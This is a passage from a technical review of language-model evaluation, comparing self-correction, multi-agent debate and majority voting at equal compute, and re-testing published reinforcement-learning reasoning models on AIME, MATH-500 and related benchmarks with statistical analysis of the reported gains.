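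Two of the falls in the last column are within the noise: GPT-3.5's 1.2 points on GSM8K and GPT-4's 2 points on CommonsenseQA, where the test had only 200 questions. GPT-4's loss of 6.5 points on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonsenseQA are too large to be noise. Wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look plausible, and a request for a review seems to push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request mattered too. After one round, Llama 2 fell from 62% to 43.5% on GSM8K when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer.

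A weak first prompt can also create an apparent gain. Self-Refine, a 2023 self-correction method, raised scores on CommonGen-Hard, a writing task with required content, from 44 to 67 using seven calls. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, the gain was 8.1 points instead of 23, a retention of 0.35. They then moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. A single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

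### Debate against a vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used three ChatGPT agents and two rounds of revision. GSM8K accuracy was 77% for a single answer, 81% for a majority vote over three answers, and 85% for debate. Each score was measured on 100 questions and had a standard error of about 4 points. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts on all 1,319 questions and added a vote over nine answers.

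| Difference on GSM8K | Du and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate minus one answer | +8.0 | +6.3 | 0.79 |
| Debate minus a vote over three | +4.0 | +0.5 | 0.13 |
| Debate minus a vote over nine | Not tested | −5.2 | n/a |

Debate scores 5.2 points lower than a baseline given the same number of calls, about twice the 95% margin for comparing two scores on this many questions. A replication that used only the single-answer baseline would have found that debate improved the score.

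Larger comparisons have found similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran the same comparison on 23 small models, testing a debate among three agents over three rounds against a vote over nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Its advantage over the vote was indistinguishable from zero on GSM8K and MMLU, and it trailed the vote by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA.

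Two years earlier, Wang, Jain and colleagues limited each method to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. This was enough for a vote among 20 answers, a debate of six agents over three rounds, or ten attempts with Reflexion, in which the model reflects on each failed attempt before trying again. Reflexion did worst, while voting did best on four of five datasets and tied on HotpotQA.

The choice of baseline also explains why so many papers found that debate worked. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods, which used about six calls per question, on nine benchmarks with four models. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a plain request for an answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, much as the original papers had reported. But across all four models, no method significantly beat chain-of-thought prompting, which took one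 call, in more than 20% of cases.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of debate's gain was already present before the agents read one another's answers. They compared a vote over the five agents' first answers with nine kinds of debate on seven benchmarks.

| Average of seven benchmarks | One answer | Best debate | Vote over the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
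| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The vote needed five calls, while debates in which every agent read all the others' responses needed at least 15. On average, discussion made the results worse than the vote alone.

The size of the vote's advantage over one answer is less certain. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% on GSM8K with one answer and 94.3% with a vote. Its one-answer score was 11 points below that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic, so part of the gain from voting may come from answers that the marking program could not read.

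### Why reading other answers adds so little

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an agent's belief as a count of support for each possible answer. An agent with three units of support for the correct answer and two for a wrong one gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. If it then reads five answers from agents like itself, it will on average see three correct and two wrong. Adding these to its counts gives six against four, which is still 0.6. In general,

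E[ p<sub>t</sub> | round t − 1 ] = p<sub>t−1</sub>

where p<sub>t</sub> is the agent's probability of answering correctly in round t. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Single debates can drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average does not move.

The result depends on the assumption that agents give a correct answer no more weight than a wrong one. If a model can recognise a good argument that it failed to produce, its probability of being correct will rise. Choi and colleagues checked this by tracking the agents' average accuracy across rounds, which stayed roughly flat. When they locked each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which requires knowing the solution, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose above 82%. A practical version, in which agents sometimes copied the majority, reached 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

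Debate also reduces the variety of answers that a vote depends on. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that the agents' answers became more alike with each round, so later answers added little new information. Answers sampled separately cannot influence one another.

### Two tests from 2026

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with isolated self-correction. In both conditions, ten agents answered, revised twice and then voted, making 30 calls in total. Debating agents read one another's reasoning, while each self-correcting agent saw only its own previous answer. The tests were GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult questions from five MMLU subjects.

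| Test | Model | One answer | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Debate's token use, relative to self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 3.4× |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 2.2× |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 3.3× |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 2.8× |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 2.2× |
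| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 2.7× |

Debate did worse in every comparison despite using at least twice as many tokens. The worst result was for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents that had a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen2.5 scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard in this condition, higher than when its agents read reasoning about the problem they were solving.

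The Qwen2.5 results on GSM-Hard come from 1,017 questions and three runs. Every other result uses only 100 questions, and at least one depends on the temperature setting. With Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Hard, debate trailed by 6 points, but at a higher temperature it led by 1.7 points, which was not a significant difference.

The large gains from self-correction seem to contradict Huang and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the first prompt, which limited the agents to concise answers of at most four lines, so revision gave them space they had lacked. A single Qwen2.5 agent given more space and instructed to check its reasoning scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, the same as ten self-correcting agents, using a tenth of their tokens. On GSM-Hard it scored 43.5%, well above the 25.6% scored under the four-line limit but below the teams.

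In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question, rather than a fixed number of calls. They compared one long answer, three answers of up to 320 tokens each, and a seven-call debate between two agents with a moderator. They used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and 150 from GSM8K.

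| Test | Model | One answer | Vote over three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| MuSiQue | Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| GSM8K | Ministral-3-8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate led only for Llama on MuSiQue, where the two methods used far from equal budgets. The median debate generated 518 tokens and the median vote 26, because the voting answers were very short. The token limits may have hurt debate on GSM8K, since each agent had only 192 tokens for its first answer. In one case, voting lowered Ministral's GSM8K score by 16 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the temperature of 0.7, which produced nonsensical arithmetic and empty answers, and a vote over such poor samples can be worse than one careful answer.

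### Where debate did help

In Hu and colleagues' results, debate helped most clearly on questions where all three votes differed. On 74 such questions for Llama on MuSiQue, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. On the other 226, it corrected 31 and made 35 wrong. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, with 14 corrected and nine made wrong when all the votes differed. But three different answers contain no majority, so debate was being compared with what amounted to a single arbitrary answer. A few more samples might have broken the tie just as well, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

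Bertalanič and Fortuna found another case that favoured debate with Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard it scored 85% alone, 86% with a vote over ten first answers, 87% with isolated self-correction and 90% with debate. Unlike the older models, its agents rarely changed their answers. In the first round of revision, 3.3% of agents moved from a wrong answer to a correct one and only 0.6% moved the other way. Debate can escape the martingale only if agents, like these, keep correct answers and give way mainly when they are wrong.

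The evidence for debate's advantage is slight. On the 100-question test, debate answered four more questions correctly than the vote. Even if debate had corrected four of the vote's errors and introduced none, a difference that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. On GSM-Hard, the same model scored 72% with debate and 73% with the vote. Debate on MMLU-Hard also used nearly 15 times as many tokens as a single answer.

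In theory, debate should work better in teams of different models, because their mistakes need not coincide. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents reached 62% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50% with isolated self-correction, while neither model's own team exceeded 48.3%. On MMLU-Hard, however, the same mixture did worse with debate, and a Qwen and Llama team did worse with debate on both tests. Zhang and colleagues report that all their debate methods improved when agents drew on different models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gives a possible reason, reporting that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. A mixed team should be compared with a vote over the same mixture of models, since adding a stronger model can raise the score without any discussion.

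One elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, did beat voting at equal cost. It has a model propose partial solutions, judge them and continue only with the promising ones. Wang, Jain and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four given numbers. With GPT-4, it won by a wide margin because voting soon stopped improving as more answers were added. It lost to voting with GPT-3.5, which lacked the ability to judge partial solutions that the method requires.

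### Which gains remain at equal cost

Debate reproducibly beats a single answer, but on most tests the gain comes from the extra attempts. Later audits summarised in *PACE* (2026) support this. In one of them, by Nguyen and colleagues, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings with equal context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *Think More or Read More?* (2026) mentions one study in which debate beat voting, but each agent in that study had its own window. With separate windows, reading other agents' answers takes no space away from an agent's own reasoning, but it still uses compute.

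Self-correction without outside feedback has the weakest record. Its early gains depended on access to the correct answers or on a poor first prompt, and they disappeared even in comparisons that ignored the method's extra model calls.

The gain from self-consistency also comes from extra attempts, but the original paper presented it that way, and it has held up on many models. It shrank on GSM8K and MATH-500 mainly because newer models make few errors there. There is still little evidence on how voting compares with a single, longer piece of reasoning that uses the same amount of compute. For Qwen2.5, one longer answer did as well as a team on MMLU-Hard and clearly worse on GSM-Hard. *PACE* also cites work by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat debate when both used the same number of thinking tokens, though this doesn't show whether the agent would have beaten a vote.

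## Re-testing released reinforcement learning models under one setup, 2025

Unlike prompts, votes and debates, training changes the model itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning. It also released a set of distilled models, made by fine-tuning much smaller models on R1's worked solutions. Anyone could download these, and within a few months several small teams had applied their own reinforcement learning to them and reported large gains. In April 2025 Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded the resulting models and tested them all under one setup. Because this was a re-evaluation, the results describe the released models more than the methods used to train them.

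### The small models that followed DeepSeek-R1

Many of the teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer a reward r, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = ( r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r) ) / std(r)

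A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Open-RS was the cheapest of these projects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B, the smallest distilled model, on 7,000 problems in a day on four GPUs, for about $42. They put the cost of two rivals built on the same model at $2,268 (STILL-3) and $3,629 (DeepScaleR). Their third model, Open-RS3, scored 46.7% on AIME'24, a reported gain of 17.9 points over the 28.8% in their table for the distilled model. Its score was also higher than the 44.6% published for OpenAI's o1-preview.

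The paper itself contains reasons for doubt. Dang and Ngo tested their own models but copied the other scores, including the baseline, from other papers. All six of their scores on AIME'24 and AMC'23 correspond to a whole number of correct answers (46.7% is 14 out of 30), as they would with a single attempt per question. Six averages over 32 attempts, the number Hochlehnert and colleagues list for Open-RS, would almost never all do so. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell, and the released models come from steps 50 and 100, where the AMC'23 scores match the peaks the paper describes. The gains on AMC'23 and AIME'24 reported in the abstract come from two different models.

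Another reason is that Dang and Ngo cut off every training answer of Open-RS3 at 3,584 tokens. Other researchers later found that the distilled model's answers to AIME'24 questions had a median length of 16,363 tokens. On hard problems, whole groups of answers probably ended before reaching a result, so the model probably learned little from them. Dang and Ngo say that the limit was too short for the hardest problems. According to the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), the DeepScaleR team raised its limit in stages, from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens.

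Other teams applied reinforcement learning directly to base models instead of distilled ones. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. SimpleRL-Zoo is a collection of models trained this way, with simple rule-based rewards and no worked solutions.

### How far the score of an unchanged model moves

Before comparing models, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much the same model's score varies. They used nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion. Two months later, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined further settings in *Evaluation is All You Need*, using 20 models, most of them built on the distilled series.

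| What changed | Largest change in score (points) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer cluster | 8 on AIME'24 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Version of the question file | 3.9 on AIME'25 | Zhu and colleagues |
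| Instruction before or after the question | 3.0 on AIME'24 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Model split over two processors | 2.2 on AIME'25 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Lettering of the answer options | 16.0 on GPQA Diamond | Zhu and colleagues |

Hochlehnert and colleagues overstate the variation between seeds when they give its standard deviation in their text as 5 to 15 points across 20 runs. The upper end is impossible on AIME because the model answers the 30 questions independently, which limits the standard deviation between runs to √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 range from 0 to 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 6. The 15 points are probably the difference between the lowest and highest runs.

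Zhu and colleagues published the scores from all 64 runs. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 31.2% on AIME'24, but single runs ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If two people each ran this model once, their scores would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. Three of the 64 runs reached 43.3%, just above the 43.1% that DeepScaleR's developers reported for their trained model. The 7B distilled model ranged from 36.7% to 70.0%, so its worst run scored below the 1.5B model's best.

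Averaging many runs solves this only if the runs differ. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues fixed the seed and ran each question 16 times. For the 1.5B model, the average stopped changing after the first run in 37 of 48 cases and after the second in the other 11, because the same seed kept producing the same text. A team that fixes its seed can therefore report an average of 16 attempts when only one or two are distinct. With different fixed seeds, such averages on AIME'24 ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%.

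The same problem seems to affect part of their own study. To measure how much a 64-run average varies by chance, they repeated each model's 64 runs under identical settings. For 18 of the 20 models, the AIME'24 average matched to one decimal place both times. Fresh random choices would typically have moved a small model's average by close to a point, so the second round probably reused the first round's random numbers. Most of the shifts they found when they moved the instruction or split the model across two processors are no larger than chance alone would produce.

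Differences between versions of the question file are a more convincing explanation. Some AIME problems refer to a diagram, which some versions of the dataset include as drawing code and others omit. Models generally did better when the diagram was included. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and some evaluation programs always put the correct option first. With the correct option first, R1-Distill-7B scored 54.7%, compared with the 49.1% DeepSeek published. Lettering the options B, A, C, D instead of A, B, C, D usually changed scores by more than 5 points.

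Top-p, like temperature, controls how random a model's choices are. It limits each choice to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a set level. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs, while higher top-p values improved scores without adding variation. Any single setting can therefore favor one model over another, so they recommend tuning both settings for each model.

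They also ran the same models on five computer clusters. Different processors round their arithmetic slightly differently, which can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. Scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for R1-Distill-7B. Chance accounts for some of this variation. Averages of ten runs have a standard error of nearly 2 points here, so five such averages would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines.

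A low limit on response length can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. R1-Distill-1.5B's median response on AIME'24 was more than 16,000 tokens long, so an 8,000-token limit would cut off over half its responses. The prompt also affected scores, with instruction-tuned models doing best when given a mathematics prompt in their own chat format (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply) and worst when given the question alone.

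Hochlehnert and colleagues write that the choice between two evaluation programs generally makes a difference of 1 to 2 points, but their table shows no difference for R1-Distill-1.5B and a gap of 4.5 points for s1.1-7B (22.2% against 17.7%). With three runs of 30 questions, the two s1.1-7B scores amount to 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the data cannot support either the 1-to-2-point figure or the 4.5-point one.

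### Reinforcement learning on distilled models

For the main comparison, the team used one type of processor and one evaluation program, with the best temperature and top-p for each model. Models could generate up to 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for those built on Qwen2.5-Math. Scores are averages of ten runs on AIME and AMC'23 and three runs on the larger tests. The larger tests include Minerva, with 272 undergraduate-level quantitative problems, and OlympiadBench, with 675 olympiad problems.

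| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 30.4 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 29.2 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 28.6 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 30.0 | 53.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 31.7 | 54.9 |
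| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 |

Open-RS3's gain of 17.9 points on AIME'24 shrank to 1.0 on re-testing because the model's score fell from 46.7% to 29.7%. A single run would score as high as 46.7% perhaps one time in a hundred, so luck is a poor explanation if the published score came from one unselected run. Luck is more plausible if the checkpoint was chosen from several. On OlympiadBench, Open-RS3's score barely changed (51.3% published, 51.8% re-tested), but its 8-point gain disappeared because the baseline rose from the copied 43.3% to 52.4%.

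Two more models the team tested, L1-Exact and L1-Max, also failed to beat the baseline on AIME'24, but their developers had trained them to write shorter answers, so these results are not evidence against anyone's claim. Among the larger models, Light-R1 scored 53.0% on AIME'24, and the 7B distilled model it was compared with scored 52.3%.

### Did only DeepScaleR hold up?

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR showed robust, significant improvements across benchmarks. They saw no significant gain for Open-RS or STILL-3, and modest gains for II-Thought and FastCuRL that "did not carry over significantly" to AIME'25. Their published standard deviations make it possible to check this. The standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is

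SE = √( (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>²) / 10 )

where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the standard deviations of single runs. On AIME'24 these are 4.8 points for the baseline and 6.6 for DeepScaleR, which gives a standard error of 2.6. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is therefore 3.2 standard errors. With ten runs on each side, anything beyond about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Gain, AIME'24 | In standard errors | Gain, AIME'25 | In standard errors |
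|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

The verdict on Open-RS stands, but the one on FastCuRL looks too harsh. FastCuRL's gain is significant on both AIME'24 and AIME'25, though only barely on AIME'25. It also scored higher than DeepScaleR on AMC'23, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and it scored 3.3 points lower on AIME'25, a difference within the noise. Neither model improved by more than half a point on Minerva. STILL-3 has a significant gain on AIME'24 and no detectable gain on AIME'25.

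The team suspected overfitting because gains were smaller on AIME'25, meaning that training or the choice of models had favoured the older test. The evidence for this is weak for the distilled models. FastCuRL's gain was 2.9 points smaller on AIME'25 than on the older test, and STILL-3's was 4.3 points smaller, but each difference is only about one standard error. A model's gain can be statistically significant on one test and not on the other without the two gains differing significantly.

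The paper's assessment is harsh partly because of the measure it uses. Its opening figure compares the new models' average scores with the spread of the baseline's single runs, and every improvement, including DeepScaleR's, falls inside that spread. This test is stricter than one based on the standard error of an average, because the standard error shrinks as runs are added while the spread of single runs stays the same. It checks whether one lucky run of the baseline could have scored as high as the new model, which is the right question for papers that report a single run. If someone ran the baseline and DeepScaleR once each on AIME'24, the baseline would tie or win about one time in five, even though DeepScaleR is better on average. But the standard error is the proper measure for deciding whether a gain exists at all, because that is a question about averages.

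Neither yardstick includes the noise from the choice of questions, which more runs cannot reduce. Suppose DeepScaleR's true gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is moderate for an average gain of 8. Over AIME'24's 30 questions, this adds a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points, and raises the combined standard error to 4.5. The gain is then 1.9 standard errors instead of 3.2. Under the same assumption, the average gain over both years' 60 questions is 2.6 standard errors for DeepScaleR and 2.1 for FastCuRL.

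MATH-500 and OlympiadBench each have hundreds of questions, so they provide better evidence about both models than AIME does. Both models improved modestly on these larger tests, DeepScaleR by 2.9 points on MATH-500 and 3.1 on OlympiadBench, and FastCuRL by 3.0 and 4.1.

### Reinforcement learning on base models

Training that starts from a base model gave much larger gains. The table shows the two groups of 7B models.

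| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 56.2 | 64.3 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| with LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 62.2 | 76.5 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| with Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 67.0 | 82.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
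| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 | 4.3 | 58.0 | 77.9 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| with Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 59.5 | 83.9 | 31.6 | 47.6 |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

On MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, all of these models beat their base by between 6 and 19 points, far more than the noise. (Some of the low base scores may reflect a poor test setup more than poor mathematics, a problem with baselines that other researchers took up soon afterwards.)

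Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared the models with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions and concluded that instruction tuning remained superior. Including two smaller groups, the comparison covered seven reinforcement learning models on six benchmarks. These models scored higher than the instruction-tuned versions in 14 of the 42 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in 27. Open Reasoner Zero had five of the 14 higher scores. Hochlehnert's team describes it as ahead on every benchmark, but it trailed by 3.3 points on Minerva.

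The comparison cannot show that instruction tuning works better than reinforcement learning, because Alibaba's instruction-tuned mathematics model had also gone through reinforcement learning. According to the model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, a rival model, Alibaba's model was trained on 2.5 million worked examples, then by reinforcement learning on 66,000 problems with 32 attempts each, guided by a separate 72-billion-parameter model that scored the answers. The comparison does show that small teams using simple rewards did not match a large company's full training process.

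The gap between the two AIME years is too large to be noise between runs, unlike with the distilled models. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25, a difference of almost five standard errors. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 and 0.1 points, respectively. The team calls this a troubling sign of overfitting. But before any of this training, the base model already outscored its instruction-tuned version on AIME'24, 20.7% to 15.7%, and trailed it on AIME'25. This suggests that at least part of what made the 2024 questions easier was already present, and contamination is an obvious candidate.

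### Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest gains. The baseline for these models, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, scored 12.3% on AIME'24 and 7.3% on AIME'25. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model raised these scores to 19.0% and 21.0% (s1.1), 30.5% and 26.0% (OpenThinker), and 53.0% and 41.0% (OpenThinker2). Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is more mature than reinforcement learning and generalises better.

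The gains were not uniform. OpenThinker2 did worse than the original OpenThinker on MATH-500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%), and on Minerva it fell a point below the baseline. The team attributes these results to training data chosen to suit the tests that OpenThinker2's developers reported. A fault in the prompting or marking could also be responsible, because it is odd for a model that solves half the AIME questions to miss nearly a fifth of the easier MATH-500 questions.

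Eurus-2 PRIME does not belong in the SFT group. According to the *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* card, its developers trained it by reinforcement learning after an initial round of SFT, and they credit the reinforcement learning with raising its AIME'24 score from 3.3% to 26.7%. The table also uses the wrong baseline, because the model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compared with that base model, it gains 15.8 points on MATH-500 and 5.3 on AIME'25, and loses 2.9 on AIME'24. Correcting the grouping moves one of the models that did well on AIME'25 from SFT to reinforcement learning.

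Under the common setup, Eurus-2 PRIME averaged 48.5% over the five tests that its developers and the re-testers both used, close to the reported 48.9%. Its scores on individual tests differed more. It scored 17.8% on AIME'24, 8.9 points below its developers' figure, and scored 5.2 points above their figure on AMC'23. Its reported gain of 16.7 points over its SFT predecessor remains untested because nobody re-ran the predecessor.

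Even with the models sorted correctly, the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning was uneven. A model fine-tuned on R1's solutions learns from a system with 671 billion parameters, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has only its own attempts and a program that marks them. The distilled models had also been through SFT on R1's answers before anyone applied reinforcement learning to them, so the easiest improvements had already been made. The comparison is more even when both methods start from the Qwen2.5-7B family. Open Reasoner Zero, trained without a teacher model, scored 19.7% on AIME'24, 59.5% on AMC'23 and 47.6% on OlympiadBench. S1.1, which did have a teacher, scored nearly the same on these tests (19.0%, 59.5% and 48.2%) but led by 5.3 points on AIME'25.

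The practical advice still holds despite this objection. For someone with a small model and access to a much stronger one, copying the stronger model's reasoning brought larger and steadier gains than the reinforcement learning of early 2025. The re-evaluation cannot establish which training method is better in itself, because it did not control for the starting model, the problems or the budget.

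### A second common setup

Tu, Wu and colleagues compared published scores with scores from their own tests in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025, revised 2026). They gave each model 32 attempts per question and used the same prompts and marking program throughout. The whole evaluation took about 3,500 hours of processor time.

| Model | Test | Reported | Re-tested | Drop |
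|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | AIME'24 | 46.70 | 30.94 | 15.76 |
| STILL-3 | AIME'24 | 39.33 | 31.46 | 7.87 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME'24 | 72.60 | 66.46 | 6.14 |
| DeepScaleR | AIME'24 | 43.10 | 38.54 | 4.56 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AIME'24 | 48.13 | 45.62 | 2.51 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME'24 | 78.60 | 77.29 | 1.31 |
| DAPO-32B | AIME'24 | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| AceReason-14B | AIME'25 | 67.40 | 66.04 | 1.36 |
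| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AIME'25 | 33.33 | 33.85 | −0.52 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | AMC'23 | 79.29 | 85.70 | −6.41 |
| Polaris-7B | AMC'23 | 89.00 | 93.59 | −4.59 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | MATH | 91.89 | 92.01 | −0.12 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | 8.71 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 60.22 | 64.56 | −4.34 |

Eight scores fell and six rose, with a median drop of 1.3 points. Scores fell in six of seven cases on AIME'24, the test these projects advertised most, but rose in five of seven on the other tests. This pattern looks more like selection than the effect of a harsher re-test, which should have lowered scores on the other tests too. A team is more likely to announce a model, or a particular checkpoint, when its score on the most visible test comes out high.

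The number of attempts explains only some of the drops. With 32 runs of a small model on AIME, the standard error is about 1 point, so the drops of 1.3 and 1.4 points could easily be noise. STILL-3's published score averaged only five attempts, but its drop is nearly three times the standard error of such an average. Polaris-7B lost 6.1 points although its developers had also averaged 32 attempts. Tu and colleagues point to differences in prompts, decoding settings and versions of the question sets.

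A lower score in a re-test doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain, because the baseline's score may have changed too. Tu and colleagues also tested the distilled model without reinforcement learning, which scored 31.15% on AIME'24, so the gains can be calculated. In the next table, the published gain is the published score minus the 28.8% that Dang and Ngo list for the distilled model, and the last column shows how much of that gain remained in the two re-tests.

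| Gain on AIME'24 | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 17.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.06 and −0.01 |
| STILL-3 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.57 and 0.03 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.3 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 0.58 and 0.52 |

DeepScaleR kept a little over half of its reported gain in both re-tests, while Open-RS3 showed no detectable gain in either. The two teams disagree about STILL-3, and the later result deserves more weight because it rests on three times as many runs. The precision-weighted average of the two results is a gain of about 2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Tu and colleagues also found gains for DeepScaleR of 6.5 points on AIME'25, 7.4 on OlympiadBench and 4.0 on Minerva, where the earlier re-test had found almost nothing.

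The re-test by Tu and colleagues also found large gains for Nemotron-Research-1.5B, which Nvidia made by training the same distilled model for much longer. It scored 45.62% on AIME'24, 14.5 points above the distilled model, and gained 9.8 points on AIME'25. Its published AIME scores had been at most slightly too high. These results correct the most pessimistic reading of the first re-test, in which Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded from the models of early 2025 that reliable recipes for reinforcement learning were still lacking.

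Chen, Liu and colleagues report similar gains in a larger model. In *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning*, they report that reinforcement learning raised the 7B distilled model's score by 12.5 points to 69.0% on AIME'24 and by 13 points to 53.6% on AIME'25. These are Nvidia's figures for its own model. But gains of similar size in both years are harder to attribute to luck or familiarity with the older questions, and Nemotron-Research-1.5B shows that large gains on distilled models can hold up under independent testing.

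### A sceptical claim that also failed to replicate

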